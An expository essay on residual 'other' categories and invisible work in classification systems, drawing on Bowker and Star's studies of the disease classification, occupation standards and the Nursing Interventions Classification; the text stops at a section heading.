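# Residual categories and invisible work in classification systems

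## What is a residual category, and why do classifications have one?

A residual category is a class for whatever does not fit the other classes in a scheme. Labels for it include "other", "miscellaneous", "none of the above" and "not elsewhere classified". For example, a transport survey might list the ways of getting to work as car, bus, train, bicycle and on foot, and then add "other". When someone ticks "other", the analysts learn only that the person used none of the five, so they cannot tell a commuter who takes a ferry from one who rides a horse.

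The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made such leftovers a subject of research in the 1990s, largely through studies of how people classify diseases and nursing work. They cared less about the label than about what people put under it, and about the work that is left out of records, budgets and research when it has no category of its own. Anyone who lists the parts of a field faces the same problem, including people who publish lists and charts of research on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

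A classification is a set of classes that somebody has designed for a purpose, with rules for putting things into them. "Train" on the transport form is a class, and so is "bricklayer" in a list of occupations. According to the textbook chapter *Understanding Classification*, categories often arise naturally but classifications never do. The United Nations Statistics Division, in *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022), requires the classes at each level of a statistical classification to be "mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive". Classes are jointly exhaustive, or complete, if every item in the population has a place, and mutually exclusive if no item has more than one.

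Both conditions keep the totals accurate. If a list of occupations is incomplete, the classes add up to fewer workers than the country has. If two classes overlap, some workers are counted twice, which is the reason Jobs and Skills Australia gives in *What is OSCA?* for allowing each job only one group. Keeping classes exclusive mostly requires making rules and following them. *Understanding Classification* gives the example of a pair of scissors that belongs in both the kitchen and the office. A household can buy a second pair, but a librarian with one copy of a book on two subjects has to follow a rule, often an arbitrary one. The librarian shelves the book by its main subject or, if the two are equal, by whichever the author treats first.

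No such rule will produce completeness, because the trouble there is a missing class. Suppose that the makers of a scheme name the classes A₁ to Aₙ for a population U. Sometimes these cover U by construction. "Under 18", "18 to 64" and "65 and over" leave no age out, and a form with those three boxes needs no "other". Lists of kinds are different. Nobody has a full inventory of occupations, diseases or research topics, and new ones turn up after the list has gone to print. Makers who promise completeness for a population like that have one device that always works, which is to add a class R for everything in U that lies outside all the named classes:

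R = U − (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ)

A residual category closes every gap in a classification and cannot overlap with a named class. A finite list needs one only when its makers promise completeness and cannot show that the named classes already cover every case. The United Nations Statistics Division takes roughly this position, leaving the judgement to the developer of each scheme.

The guarantee loses information, because the members of R may have nothing in common except that they fit none of the other categories. What R contains also depends as much on the list as on the items. Adding "ferry" to the transport form moves ferry passengers out of "other", even though they travel the same way as before. In a scheme with several levels, one residual category can contain another. The International Labour Organization's list of occupations has a group called "Other Health Professionals", which includes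 a smaller group for health professionals not elsewhere classified. A maker who dislikes the look of "other" can instead use a catch-all category, which has a name of its own (such as "general services") but is so broad that it works like a residual one. The scheme then has no category labeled as a remainder, but a reader learns hardly more about the items than before.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1937) used the phrase "residual category" in *The Structure of Social Action* to describe theories. He divided a theory's categories into positive ones, which the theorist defines sharply, and residual ones, for facts that the theorist knows about but can identify only by their failure to fit. On his view, a theorist can mention a fact without accounting for it, so a critic can find where a theory needs work by looking for its residual categories. R above is a residual category in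 exactly this sense, although Parsons was not writing about forms and filing systems.

### Leftovers, vague answers and refusals

"Other" is easily confused with several labels that appear near it on forms or in data files. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, collected ten of them, some from Statistics New Zealand, and called them all residual, but they record different problems. "None of the above" and "not elsewhere specified" mean that the list lacks a suitable category. "Not further defined" and "response unidentifiable" mean that the answer gave too little information. "Don't know", "refused to answer", "not stated" and "incoherent" describe what the respondent did. "Response outside scope" means that the answer fell outside limits set by the survey's makers, and "repeated value" presumably marks an error in the data.

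Statisticians keep most of these separate. The examples below come from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian and New Zealand Standard Classification of Occupations* (2006), except the council member, who comes from one of its entries, *Unit Group 1113 Legislators* (2006). Codes beginning with 99 are New Zealand's.

| Answer on the form | Code | Label | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal community council member | 111399 | Legislators, not elsewhere classified | The job is clear, but the list has no class for it |
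| Internal medicine specialist | 253300 | Not further defined | The answer fits a group of occupations but no single one |
| Public servant | 997000 | Response unidentifiable | The answer is too vague for any one class |
| Housewife, pensioner or student | 999000 | Response outside scope | The list covers only work for pay or profit |
| (blank) | 999999 | Not stated | There is nothing to classify |

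"Not elsewhere classified" (NEC) is the label for an item that is well described but has no class of its own. A census clerk could learn more about the council member's job and the code would stay the same. The internal medicine specialist, by contrast, would move into a named class if the record added the word "cardiologist". Medical classifications use the label "not otherwise specified" (NOS) for an item recorded with too little detail for a finer class, such as a hospital record that reads "pneumonia" and gives no cause. The nearest counterpart in the occupation standard is "not further defined". Adding a class helps only with NEC items. NOS items need a better question or a clerk who takes more time to get the details.

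Statistical agencies strictly distinguish residual categories from codes for vague or missing answers. The Australian Bureau of Statistics warns coders not to "dump" answers in the residual classes just because they lack detail, and the United Nations Statistics Division advises coding a vague answer to whatever level of the hierarchy it supports. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare counts "other" and "nec" as proper values of a variable, separate from the supplementary codes for missing data. The Bureau notes that the supplementary codes would be empty if every respondent gave a detailed answer within scope. The NEC classes would still be just as full, because they result from how the list of categories is drawn up.

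In practice, answers do not sort as cleanly as the codes suggest. Star points out that people refuse to answer because they are afraid, because they object to whoever is asking, or because they do not understand the question. "None of the above" can also cover something that the respondent would rather not name, and the coder sees only the tick. This is a good reason not to read too much into any one code, but hardly a reason to merge them, because a refusal and a missing class are different problems even when a coder cannot always tell them apart.

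The housewife's code marks a scope exclusion, which is a stated decision to leave something out of a classification. The standard covers only jobs "for pay or profit", which leaves out voluntary work, and it also excludes occupations that are illegal throughout both countries. Excluded items do not go in "other", because the scheme was never meant to cover them. A worker whom the survey never reached has no code at all, not even "not stated". On a list of research, the counterpart is uncollected work, which falls within the compiler's scope but which the compiler's search missed. Expanding "other" would not bring in excluded or uncollected items.

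### The size rule

The Bureau put an occupation in an NEC ("not elsewhere classified") class because of its "lack of numerical significance in Australia or New Zealand". By that general rule, the council members lacked a class of their own because there were too few of them. Each occupation in the 2006 standard has a six-digit code, and the first four digits identify its "unit group", a small family of related jobs. In every unit group, the makers reserved the ending 99 for an NEC class, to use if needed. At the time they needed 77 of these, in a scheme with 998 occupations and 358 unit groups. Higher up, they had 21 "other" unit groups, eight "miscellaneous" groups at the next level and three more "other" groups above that.

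*Conceptual basis of ANZSCO* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2021) recommends that an occupation ideally contain between 300 and 10,000 people in Australia, or between 100 and 5,000 in New Zealand. For a unit group, the ranges are 5,000 to 30,000 and 3,000 to 10,000. These ranges are meant to keep classes large enough to produce usable statistics. In a survey that samples one worker in 300, an occupation of 300 people yields one respondent on average, too few to estimate wages or hours. Agencies also have to suppress figures when table cells are very small. The Bureau concedes that size cannot be the only criterion, since classes trimmed to fit the ranges would not always be meaningful, and it made exceptions for occupations of "particular strategic or labour market significance".

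Australia replaced this standard in December 2024 with a national one, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *OSCA* (2024), but the principle remains. The Bureau's *OSCA maintenance strategy* (2025) allows updates to retire an occupation that falls below the minimum, so a trade can lose its class by shrinking, even if its members' work hasn't changed. The Bureau's *Australian Standard Classification of Cultural and Ethnic Groups (ASCCEG)* applies the same principle to people's backgrounds. A group gets its own class only if significant numbers of its members live in Australia, and other groups go to the nearest NEC class.

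Star objected that counting is the wrong test for some things. Under the occupation rule, she wrote, "Prime Minister" becomes an insignificant leftover, and a similar rule for diseases would do the same to a rare case of bubonic plague. Her first example misdescribes the standard. The 2006 edition lists "Prime Minister" by name as a specialisation within the class "Member of Parliament", along with senators and state premiers. The people in the leftover class for legislators were members of Aboriginal community councils and councillors of Aboriginal land councils.

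Does the correction damage her argument? Not much, I would have to be a very literal reader to think so, 

a defender of Star might reply, and the reply is fair. A prime minister escaped the leftovers only because a larger class of similar people stood nearby to absorb the office, and the Bureau's own exceptions for strategic occupations concede that numbers alone do not settle what deserves a name. Plague is the better example in any case. Star separates two uses of an information system: estimating how common things are, and watching for a single event that matters. For the first, one case of plague is noise. For an epidemiologist on watch it is the whole point of keeping records, and a size rule that suits the statistician will bury it. She offers no simple corrective, and the exceptions suggest that the Bureau had none either, beyond judgement.

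Absorbing a small group into a larger named class can hide it about as well as putting it in "other" does. Osteopathy Australia complains in its *ANZSCO Consultation 4 submission response* that osteopaths, who are too few for a unit group of their own, share published figures with professions that offer different services, so readers can learn little about osteopathy from them. The association has an obvious interest in the matter, but the problem applies to small groups generally.

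### How much a short list leaves over

The makers of a classification could shrink its residual category by naming more classes, but they stop at some point, usually because users won't work with a very long list. Star and Bowker (1998), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on classification, described this choice for the designers of the International Classification of Diseases. A list that did justice to the terms medical staff use around the world would be huge and unwieldy, while physicians filling in forms will use only a much shorter one.

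A small calculation gives an idea of the price. Suppose that a field has 100 topics and that their sizes are proportional to 1/rank: the second topic is half as large as the first, the third a third as large, and so on. Taking the largest topic as 1, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.187

and the ten largest topics come to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.929. Naming those ten therefore leaves 1 − 2.929/5.187, or about 44% of all items, in "other". Longer lists do better, but slowly.

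| Topics named | Sum of their sizes | Share left over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.929 | 44% |
| 20 | 3.598 | 31% |
| 50 | 4.499 | 13% |
| 78 | 4.940 | 5% |

Adding a tenth named category moves about 1.9% of the items out of the residual category, and adding a fiftieth moves only 0.4%, but each makes the list one line longer. A designer who doesn't want to tire readers has good reason to stop adding categories early.

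When ten topics are named, "other" is more than twice as large as the largest named topic, which has 19% of the items. Yet "other" consists of 90 topics, each with under 2% of the items. Someone who judges the topics by size one at a time will correctly find each of the 90 too small to name, and may never notice that together they hold more items than any named topic. "Other" remains the largest class until 37 topics are named. Residual answers can also spoil the data around them. Star notes that if they cluster in one area of a large survey, all the data in that area may become statistically useless.

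These figures assume a distribution that real fields may not follow. If the 100 topics were equal in size, naming ten would leave 90% of the items in "other". If size fell with the square of the rank, naming the ten largest would leave about 5%. The number of topics is also an assumption, and it depends partly on how finely someone divides the field. With 1,000 topics and the original 1/rank pattern, naming the ten largest would leave 61% of the items in "other".

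## What did Bowker and Star find in the "other" bins?

Residual categories appear throughout Bowker and Star's best-known book, though no chapter is devoted to them. *Sorting Things Out* (1999) uses case studies to examine how classifications come to govern so much of modern life while hardly anyone notices them. The longest case is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list for coding illnesses and causes of death, whose archives the two sociologists read in Geneva. Other cases cover tuberculosis patients, whose test results helped decide how long a sanatorium would keep them, and the apartheid state's sorting of South Africans by race. Bowker and Star also attended meetings of American nurses who were drawing up a classification of nursing work.

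Bowker and Star found their first residuals in their own lives. One author's computer desktop held seven residual folders, among them "misc.", "misc. correspondence" and "fun". Star traced her interest to her childhood in Rhode Island, where children greeted a newcomer with "what are you?" and expected an answer like "half-Portuguese, one-quarter Italian and one-quarter Armenian". Her answer was half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English, and some of the children asked whether that meant she wasn't Catholic.

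None of the working classification systems that Bowker and Star examined was consistent, mutually exclusive in its categories, and complete, and they doubted that any could be. In a related paper, *How things (actor-net)work*, Bowker and Star (2002) argued that a single "other" category may show a bias or what the makers of a scheme valued. Because such categories are everywhere, they also saw them as evidence of how modern cultures in general sort things.

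The case studies suggest that people who keep long lists of categories usually end up with leftovers, for rather practical reasons. The blog post *Calling SV IA’s…* carried the notice of a 2008 talk with the title that Star later gave to her paper on residuals. The notice calls residuals "ubiquitous in all working classification systems" because something always escapes formal description, and it credits Gödel, among others, with having noticed this. That claim is too strong. Three age brackets can cover everybody, and Gödel's theorem concerns what formal systems of arithmetic can prove, so it doesn't apply to a census office's list of occupations.

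### How the disease list makes its leftovers

The first ICD had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. Paper later stopped being the limit, but the patience of doctors did not. A 1927 manual on deaths with simultaneous causes had some 8,300 terms, and the number of possible pairs is

8,300 × 8,299 / 2 ≈ 34.4 million

Bowker and Star report that a complete guide to filling in a death certificate would have run to 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Most physicians find the form boring and clinically unimportant, so they would not consult such a guide and do what is practical instead. Studies of death certificates show that doctors have favourite categories, which vary by region, and that autopsy findings, which are rarely available, often differ from the code on the form.

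Users of the list also disagree about how many categories it should have. A League of Nations committee of statisticians noted in 1927 that practising specialists wanted more categories and urban statisticians wanted fewer. Any compromise will leave specialists with some cases that have no category.

Residual categories were heavily used from the start. In mid-nineteenth-century Paris, officials ascribed more than 10% of deaths to "other causes". A Berlin table from around 1900 lists 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis, and 12,844 of plain "bronchitis", so about 88% of the cases were too vague for either of the finer classes. These cases were "not otherwise specified" rather than "other", and they were common because Berlin's doctors were reluctant to hand over useful information. The people revising the ICD understood this difference, and by 1910 they were separating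 "other diseases" from "unknown or badly defined diseases". They valued the second heading because it indicated how far the rest of their figures fell short of the truth.

Some deaths considered shameful are recorded under named causes and never reach a residual code. If the family will see the certificate, a doctor may record syphilis as heart failure, or suicide as a stroke. Bowker and Star also found that a clerk could file deaths that relatives attributed to spirit possession under "non-existent disease", because the World Health Organization did not recognise the cause but wanted the data.

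### Spreading them thin

The designers of the ICD dealt with leftover cases mainly by spreading them across the list. "Not elsewhere classified" occurs throughout, but never as a top-level class. Bowker and Star explain that the designers could neither remove the uncertainty nor tell how much of it there was, so they made sure it wouldn't be concentrated in any single disease or place. Star later warned that such concentrations can ruin a whole area of a survey.

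Because the residual categories were scattered through the list, a reader of the tables had to add up the rows to see their combined size. Jacques Bertillon, the French statistician who drew up the first version of the list, estimated that combining them would put over half the causes of death in Paris in 1900 under "other."

The committee tried to keep the openly residual categories small. During an early revision, the American delegates proposed dropping "children's convulsions" and one form of "eclampsia" (another kind of seizure) as ill-defined. The committee refused because the deaths would then go to "unknown causes" and discredit the statistics. It kept the vague "hemorrhage" for much the same reason. Convulsions and hemorrhages can have many causes, so these headings worked as catch-all categories. A small "other" category may mean that the makers of a list know their subject well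 or that they have kept a few vague names, and its size alone doesn't show which.

Residual codes are still useful because they let doctors admit that they don't know. A form that forced everyone to be precise would produce figures that look more reliable than they are. Unfortunately, doctors in a hurry can also use residual codes to finish early.

### Whose falls get a code

The American version of the ICD's ninth edition had specific codes for falls from a cliff, chair, wheelchair, bed, commode or piece of playground equipment, but put falls from a tree, haystack or embankment under "other fall from one level to another". Among things that bite, the index listed centipedes and chiggers separately but divided snakes only into venomous and non-venomous, although people in the rural tropics have good reason to want more detail.

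The history of the ICD gives some support to the view that these codes reflect the outlook of industrial countries. The first ICD drew partly on the mortality tables of six European countries. It gave little coverage to tropical diseases, and health services in Africa and south-east Asia had to produce their own modifications.

The falls are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. They come from an edition adapted for the United States, where hospitals presumably see more people who have fallen out of bed than off a haystack, so naming the common falls and grouping the rare ones follows the size rule. To show that designers neglected a group, a critic has to show that it was numerous in the population the list was meant to cover and still had no class. Patients with tropical diseases meet that test under a list meant for the whole world, but Americans who fell out of trees probably don't.

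The choice of how fine to make categories often has financial consequences. Bowker and Star recall an earlier study, by Star and Elihu Gerson, of a health insurance company's codes. Doctors wanted the finest possible categories so that they could claim for each procedure separately, while data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted broad ones, which were quicker to use. Outsiders saw only the forms and a codebook, not the dispute. A list can also be lopsided without anybody intending it, since, as Star and Bowker observed in their journal introduction, designers may simply absorb the dominant views as common sense.

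### People who belong in two places

The leftovers so far are cases that fit none of the categories on a list. The book also discusses people who fit two categories but are allowed only one.

Bowker and Star build their account on the "community of practice", a group of people, such as violinists, who do something together and share its tools and habits. A newcomer becomes a member as the group's objects and categories stop seeming strange. Eventually the categories are "naturalized", meaning that members have forgotten that anyone made them. Everyone belongs to several communities, though, and what seems natural in one may seem peculiar in another. This usually causes little trouble. A scuba diver, for example, can leave diving behind on Monday morning. But race and sex affect nearly everything a person does, so someone whose communities disagree about them has to manage the disagreement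 all day.

Objects can also have several memberships. In the book's example, one clerk entering records in a medical database thinks of abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while another thinks of it as a routine procedure and puts it in. A third person who later compiles statistics from the database cannot tell that the two sets of records do not match.

Bowker and Star argue that multiple membership is the normal condition of people and things, and that treating it as an accident is a mistake. Following the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, they use "monster" for something that a community cannot absorb into its taken-for-granted categories. When people deny that multiple membership is legitimate, monsters appear, and the residual categories "become clogged and bloated".

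Bowker and Star don't explain the mechanism further, but the ordinary rules of classification suggest one. Making classes mutually exclusive keeps the totals correct because each person is counted once, but someone who fits two classes must then either give one up or go under "other". Designers could avoid this by adding a class for each combination, but few will, because the number grows quickly. Five classes have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations, of which only five are single classes, so the designers would have to add 26 more.

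In October 1997 the United States government let people choose more than one race in its routine data collection, including the census. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the change, fearing that it would blur distinctions that policy depended on. If the argument about bloating is right, fewer people should end up under "other" once they can tick two boxes, other things being equal. A statistician could check this, but the book came out before the next census and offers no such count, so "clogged and bloated" remains a plausible conjecture.

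The book's most terrible case, apartheid, fits the conjecture badly. The South African state sorted people into four main groups, one of them "Coloured", for people of mixed race. Over 100,000 people formally appealed their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals. "Coloured" was arguably a catch-all category, but the people in it stayed in the records. They suffered because officials had put them in a named class and enforced it, down to where they could live and work. The tuberculosis patients also had a category, and their doctors measured them constantly. Much of the harm in *Sorting Things Out* comes from putting people in classes, so evidence for a theory about people left out of every class has to come from elsewhere.

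### Counting cases and watching for one

Eight years later, in *Enacting silence*, Star and Bowker (2007) returned to the people in the leftover classes. They defined residual categories as those which "cannot be formally represented" within a given classification system, and argued that exploring them is ethical and political work. The definition makes better sense applied to the cases in a residual class than to the class itself, because "not elsewhere classified" has a code like any other class. The code records that a case differed from everything on the list, but not what made it different.

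Star's 2010 paper distinguishes systems that count many cases from those that watch for one. The leftovers from a survey are small groups, while those from a monitoring network are signals. A squiggle on a seismometer may come from an earthquake, a nuclear explosion or an equipment fault, and the operators file the faults as things that didn't really happen. Such oddities may count as a phenomenon only when they pile up and somebody notices them systematically.

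Another problem arises when analysts apply a result about a group to one person, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. Star had heard that credit-card firms raised customers' ratings for buying speciality birdseed and lowered them for buying a skull-shaped gear knob. But someone who buys the knob may be a very careful driver, or a Buddhist who contemplates mortality while driving. The firm has no reason to find out, because such exceptions hardly affect its overall predictions.

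Star's main example is the early history of AIDS. Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that first shows on the skin, had been a rare disease of elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent. In the late 1970s it began to appear in San Francisco, mostly among younger men who had been healthy. As cases mounted, it seemed to be a disease of gay men, and one of its early names was GRID, for "gay-related immune deficiency". People who caught it from blood transfusions, and health workers who fell ill, did not fit the name. For several years, she writes, they remained "not elsewhere categorized". Most public health officials took years to recognise that bisexual men were passing the disease to wives and girlfriends. There was no blood marker until 1985.

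This story does not quite match the theory. Kaposi's sarcoma already had a name, so the first patients were not classified under "other". The link between this cancer and an unexpected group of patients had no name, and only someone who was watching and knew what was usual would have seen it. By the formula for a residual category, a new class can only take cases out of the remainder, and the transfusion patients were no worse classified after the label "gay-related" than before it. But the formula cannot capture the label's other effect, which was to give doctors an explanation. An explanation that covers most of the cases gives people a reason to stop puzzling over the rest.

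A record that looks complete can also hide a case that doesn't fit its category. Star once met a homeless man in San Diego who had a prescription for HIV drugs and sold them to buy food. He appeared in the statistics as a patient receiving treatment. Health officials knew such things happened, as she acknowledges, but no figure for the drugs' effectiveness would have shown his case.

She also thought it mattered how many people share a leftover class and whether they know of one another. An adolescent with Kaposi's sarcoma in 1979 might well have felt like the only one in the world. Twenty million people in the same position can become a social movement, and during the 1980s AIDS activists used pickets, sit-ins and boycotts to press for research and funding for it. Their example suggests that a group without a category need not stay without support, though it may have to do a lot of work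 first.

Star argues that leftovers go unexamined for so long largely because they are convenient. She compares them to the kitchen drawer that holds small scissors, a few stamps and a blurred receipt that might one day matter for taxes. People put things there so that they can get on with what they care about. They treat the residual as a resource rather than a topic, a distinction she takes from ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies how people produce everyday order. Someone searching a rubbish dump for food or antiques, by contrast, examines the leftovers very closely.

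Star allows for exceptions, including the campaigners who got homosexuality removed from the American manual of mental disorders and the designers of large surveys, who have to manage their residual categories to get any results. The ICD committee, which argued over convulsions and hemorrhage, belongs with the survey designers. So her observation, which she bases on experience rather than a count, seems truer of people who fill in forms or read the published tables than of people who design them.

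### Objections

Early reviewers liked *Sorting Things Out*. In *College & Research Libraries*, the review *Sorting Things Out* (2000) called the book scholarly and well documented. Ross (2000), in *Metapsychology*, recommended it to anyone whose life classification systems had affected, and added that "social constructivism" only roughly described its approach. The book's argument about residuals still has weak points.

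One is the evidence, which consists of cases that the authors chose. Their concluding chapter lists classifications of diseases, viruses, tuberculosis, race and nursing work, and all but one of those are medical. Bowker and Star defend the choice. They deliberately did not begin with the psychiatric manual, where everyone could already see that the categories were political, and took the ICD first because its politics were quieter. If moral choices are at work even there, the thought goes, they are probably at work in most lists. I find no fault with that

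as a way of showing that dull classifications can have politics in them. It does much less to show how common a given problem is, and it gives no idea of size. Nobody could work out from these cases what share of unclassified work goes short of money, and the authors do not claim otherwise.

A second weakness is that the word "residual" covers more and more as the work goes on. Star's paper starts with boxes on a survey, moves to insults such as "weirdo" and "freak", and then proposes that every society has its Others and shows its moral order in how it treats them. These are different things. A person can tick "none of the above" and suffer no harm. Gay men in the 1980s were outsiders, but they were, if anything, classified too precisely. Star recounts that insurers who could not ask about sexual preference turned down single men between 18 and 40 who lived in the wrong part of San Francisco.

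Star offers a partial answer. She writes that a residual is always residual relative to some set of questions, so the same man can be central to an insurer's profile and a leftover in a medical study that doesn't cover how he lives. She also insists that researchers have to study formal codes and lived experience together, because they cannot tell from the codes alone who is behind them. This is sensible advice, but it does not justify the step from one meaning to the other. Someone who finds a large "other" category on a form still needs separate evidence that the people or the work inside it fared badly.

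A third objection starts from Bowker and Star's own concession that every category inevitably favours some point of view and silences another. If so, showing that a particular scheme silences someone is no criticism of it, since any replacement would do the same. Bowker and Star call the choice of categories "not bad, but dangerous", and they grant that people cannot do without systems whose workings they ignore. They object to a scheme that makes one group visible by making another suffer, especially when the decision is so embedded in forms and software that nobody can revisit it. A critic can still argue against a particular scheme, because schemes differ in whom they leave out, how this harms those people, and how hard it is to get a category changed. But the critic has to compare the scheme with one that somebody could actually have used.

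## How does work become invisible when no category names it?

A classification can leave out work because people do not think of it as work. In *Invisible Work*, the American sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels (1987) argued that people usually associate work with a wage, so they hardly count housework, volunteering and the care of relatives, however tiring or skilled these are. Women do much of this work, and onlookers tend to attribute their skill to temperament. If a volunteer keeps a committee from quarrelling, for example, the other members say she is good with people and don't ask how she learned to do it or what would happen if she stopped.

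The Australian and New Zealand occupation standard draws the same line when it excludes housewives. Such lines can change, and Canada's 1996 census did ask about unpaid work. But lack of pay explains only part of the problem. American hospitals paid their nurses, yet for a long time kept hardly any lasting record of what they did. In the broader sense that covers both cases, invisible work is work that others need but that the people who decide on rewards and resources don't see, and that is missing from the records they rely on.

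### How paid work goes unseen

Star and Strauss (1999) argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People recognise work by indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and these indicators differ between settings. A man carrying a piano upstairs is visibly straining, and the piano ends up somewhere new. A night nurse listening to a patient's breathing shows no strain and produces no object, and if she catches a problem early, the patient's condition doesn't change, as intended. Another nurse would recognise her listening as work, but an accountant looking at the payroll would not.

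Star and Strauss described three ways in which work becomes invisible. Sometimes people see the result but treat the worker as a "non-person". Their example is the domestic servant, whose employer notices the clean floor but talks in front of her as if she weren't there. Sometimes people see the worker but take what she does for granted, as with much nursing. Visitors who watch a nurse straighten the blankets would never list it among the patient's treatments. And sometimes managers rely on abstract measures and stop looking at either the worker or the work.

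*A Web on the Wind* (Nardi 1998), the introduction to the journal issue that carried the paper, gives a good example of such measures. Telephone companies treated operators' work as routine and scripted it second by second to save money. Michael Muller studied the operators at one company, US West, and found that they did a good deal of problem-solving for callers who did not quite know what to ask for. Nardi mentions a caller whose heating has gone off and who wants to know whom to call. The company's timings would show only that an operator who helped this caller took longer.

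Adding a category helps mainly with background work. It does little for domestic servants, whose occupation has had a name for centuries. At the telephone company, a category was part of the problem, because managers and researchers had a standard call in mind and overlooked how much real calls varied.

Articulation work, the coordinating and repairing that keeps other people's tasks fitting together when something unexpected happens, is especially prone to become invisible. Head nurses do a great deal of it, as do secretaries, parents and air traffic controllers. Bowker and Star give the example of a talk whose host has forgotten to order a projector, so somebody has to print a handout in a hurry. The day's programme will list the talk but not the printing, and if the handout is ready in time, the audience has no reason to think anything went wrong.

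Articulation work is hard to list because its content depends on what has gone wrong. A scheme can have categories for giving a drug and taking an X-ray, but rescheduling the X-ray because the drug has made the patient sick fits neither. Articulation work also has low standing. According to *The Invisible Work of Nurses*, people have generally treated nurses' organising work as an adjunct to nursing at best, and at worst as something that keeps them from their "real work" with patients. Even workers themselves leave it out when they describe their jobs. Nardi recounts the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's study of artificial intelligence researchers, who described their work as programming or designing systems and left out the meetings they needed to get it done.

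### A list of what nurses do

Bowker, Star and Spasser, in *Classifying Nursing Work*, describe how hospitals used to remove nursing from their records. A 1990 textbook on medical records describes hospitals that took nurses' notes out of patients' files at discharge to make the files less bulky. They stored the notes somewhere less accessible until the time limit for lawsuits had passed, then destroyed them. Doctors considered the notes irrelevant to medical research, and accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. Bowker and Star's book quotes a nurse who protested, "I am not a bed!" By one estimate, nurses spent 28 to 34% of their time handling information, much of it for the doctors and administrators who later had no use for the notes.

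The nursing researchers Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek led a University of Iowa team that set out to change this with the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), a list of the treatments that nurses perform. The team wanted standard names so that researchers could compare how patients in different hospitals responded to the same nursing care, using companion lists of nursing diagnoses and outcomes. It also wanted nursing to have its own body of knowledge, which would help nurses defend their profession's independence. Finally, hospitals were moving their records onto computers, and work that a computer could not code might disappear from those records.

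Each nursing intervention in the classification has a label, a definition, a set of activities for carrying it out and a short list of readings, according to *Nursing interventions classification (NIC)* (1995). "Epidural Analgesia Administration" means "preparation and delivery of narcotic analgesics into the epidural space". The researchers made a preliminary list, and a large network of nurses narrowed it down, tested it through surveys and focus groups, and proposed additions. The first edition, in May 1992, had 336 interventions, which the team sorted into 26 classes and six broader domains. The eighth and current edition has 614 interventions in 30 classes and seven domains, and each intervention has its own code number, according to the University of Iowa College of Nursing. Cheryl Wagner and her fellow editors added 60 of these interventions in that edition of *Nursing Interventions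 Classification (NIC)*.

The list also includes humor. The Iowa team defined it as helping the patient to appreciate "what is funny, amusing, or ludicrous" in order to establish a relationship, among other aims, and divided it into fifteen activities. These include finding out what kinds of humor the patient likes, observing whether the patient typically laughs or smiles, and selecting suitable material, such as a picture of a forbidding authority figure in underwear. A nurse who cheers up a frightened patient is doing something useful, even if the list is easy to make fun of. Before 1992, she would have had no category to record that work under.

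Some nursing work was left off the list, partly for political reasons. At first the team defined an intervention as "any direct-care treatment that a nurse performs on behalf of a client", which excluded work away from the bedside. One team member explained in an interview that nurses think of nursing as laying hands on patients, and would have ignored a list that began anywhere else. Then somebody brought up resuscitation carts, which nurses have to check on every shift. If the list omitted this work, hospitals using it would not be reimbursed for the time, so the team widened the definition to include indirect care.

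*Nurses' use and delegation of indirect care interventions* (1996) reports a survey of 171 nurses about 26 indirect care tasks that went into the second edition of the Nursing Interventions Classification. The current edition also includes "Supply Chain Management". An entry on Encyclopedia.pub gathers later time studies, in which nurses spent 22 to 38% of their time on direct care and 26 to 50% on indirect care. In those hospitals, a list of only direct care tasks would have missed about a quarter to half of the nurses' time.

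The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) left administrative care, such as supervising other nurses, out of its first two editions. The first edition also omitted leech therapy, despite research supporting it, because earlier nursing classifications had been ridiculed and leeches sounded medieval. Leech therapy was added once the classification had a reputation. Community health and social-psychological nursing were thinly covered because the developers came mostly from other specialties. This work seems to have been left uncollected rather than deliberately excluded. Time studies also needed a residual category, "associated activities", for whatever nurses did that matched no NIC concept. Of these three kinds of omission, only the associated activities would have appeared in anyone's figures as a leftover.

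### Comparability, visibility and control

Bowker and Star studied the project with the sociologist Stefan Timmermans. They read the minutes of its meetings, interviewed its members and sat in on its discussions. They concluded that the designers of a list of work want three things that conflict with one another.

Comparability means that a code stands for the same work everywhere. If "injection" means a needle in one country and a suppository in another, the two countries' counts can't be added together. The Iowa team therefore asked each hospital to adopt all the labels and definitions unchanged and to make only modest changes to the activities listed under them. As a result, the list was longer than any one hospital or specialty needed. A geriatric hospital has no use for "Newborn Care", and in the team's validation studies several specialties would routinely have used between 20 and 80%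 of the terms.

Making neglected work visible means recording it, which favours more entries and more detailed ones, but nurses have to read them. Experienced nurses who tested the system used the label "NSS", for "no shit, Sherlock", for entries that told them what any nurse knows, such as shaking down a thermometer after taking a temperature. Entries explicit enough for novices can insult experienced nurses, who may then not fill in the form.

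Bowker, Star and Timmermans used "control" to mean how much the list settles in advance and how much it leaves to the nurse's judgement. Comparability causes the most trouble here. If two wards carry out "Cough Enhancement" differently, the code hides the difference, and a comparison of their patients may be misleading. Some of the hospitals testing the system wanted the activities fixed for this sort of reason, so that software could match a diagnosis to a single well-defined set of steps. The Iowa team refused. It named the interventions but did not fix the activities, partly to respect local practice and partly because accountants find it harder to assign parts of a job to cheaper staff when they cannot see what the parts are.

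So the team made nursing visible down to a certain depth and kept it obscure below that, on purpose. I find this the most interesting decision in the whole project

would be a natural reaction from a reader who expected a campaign for visibility, because the campaigners themselves did not want full visibility.

### From a missing code to a smaller budget

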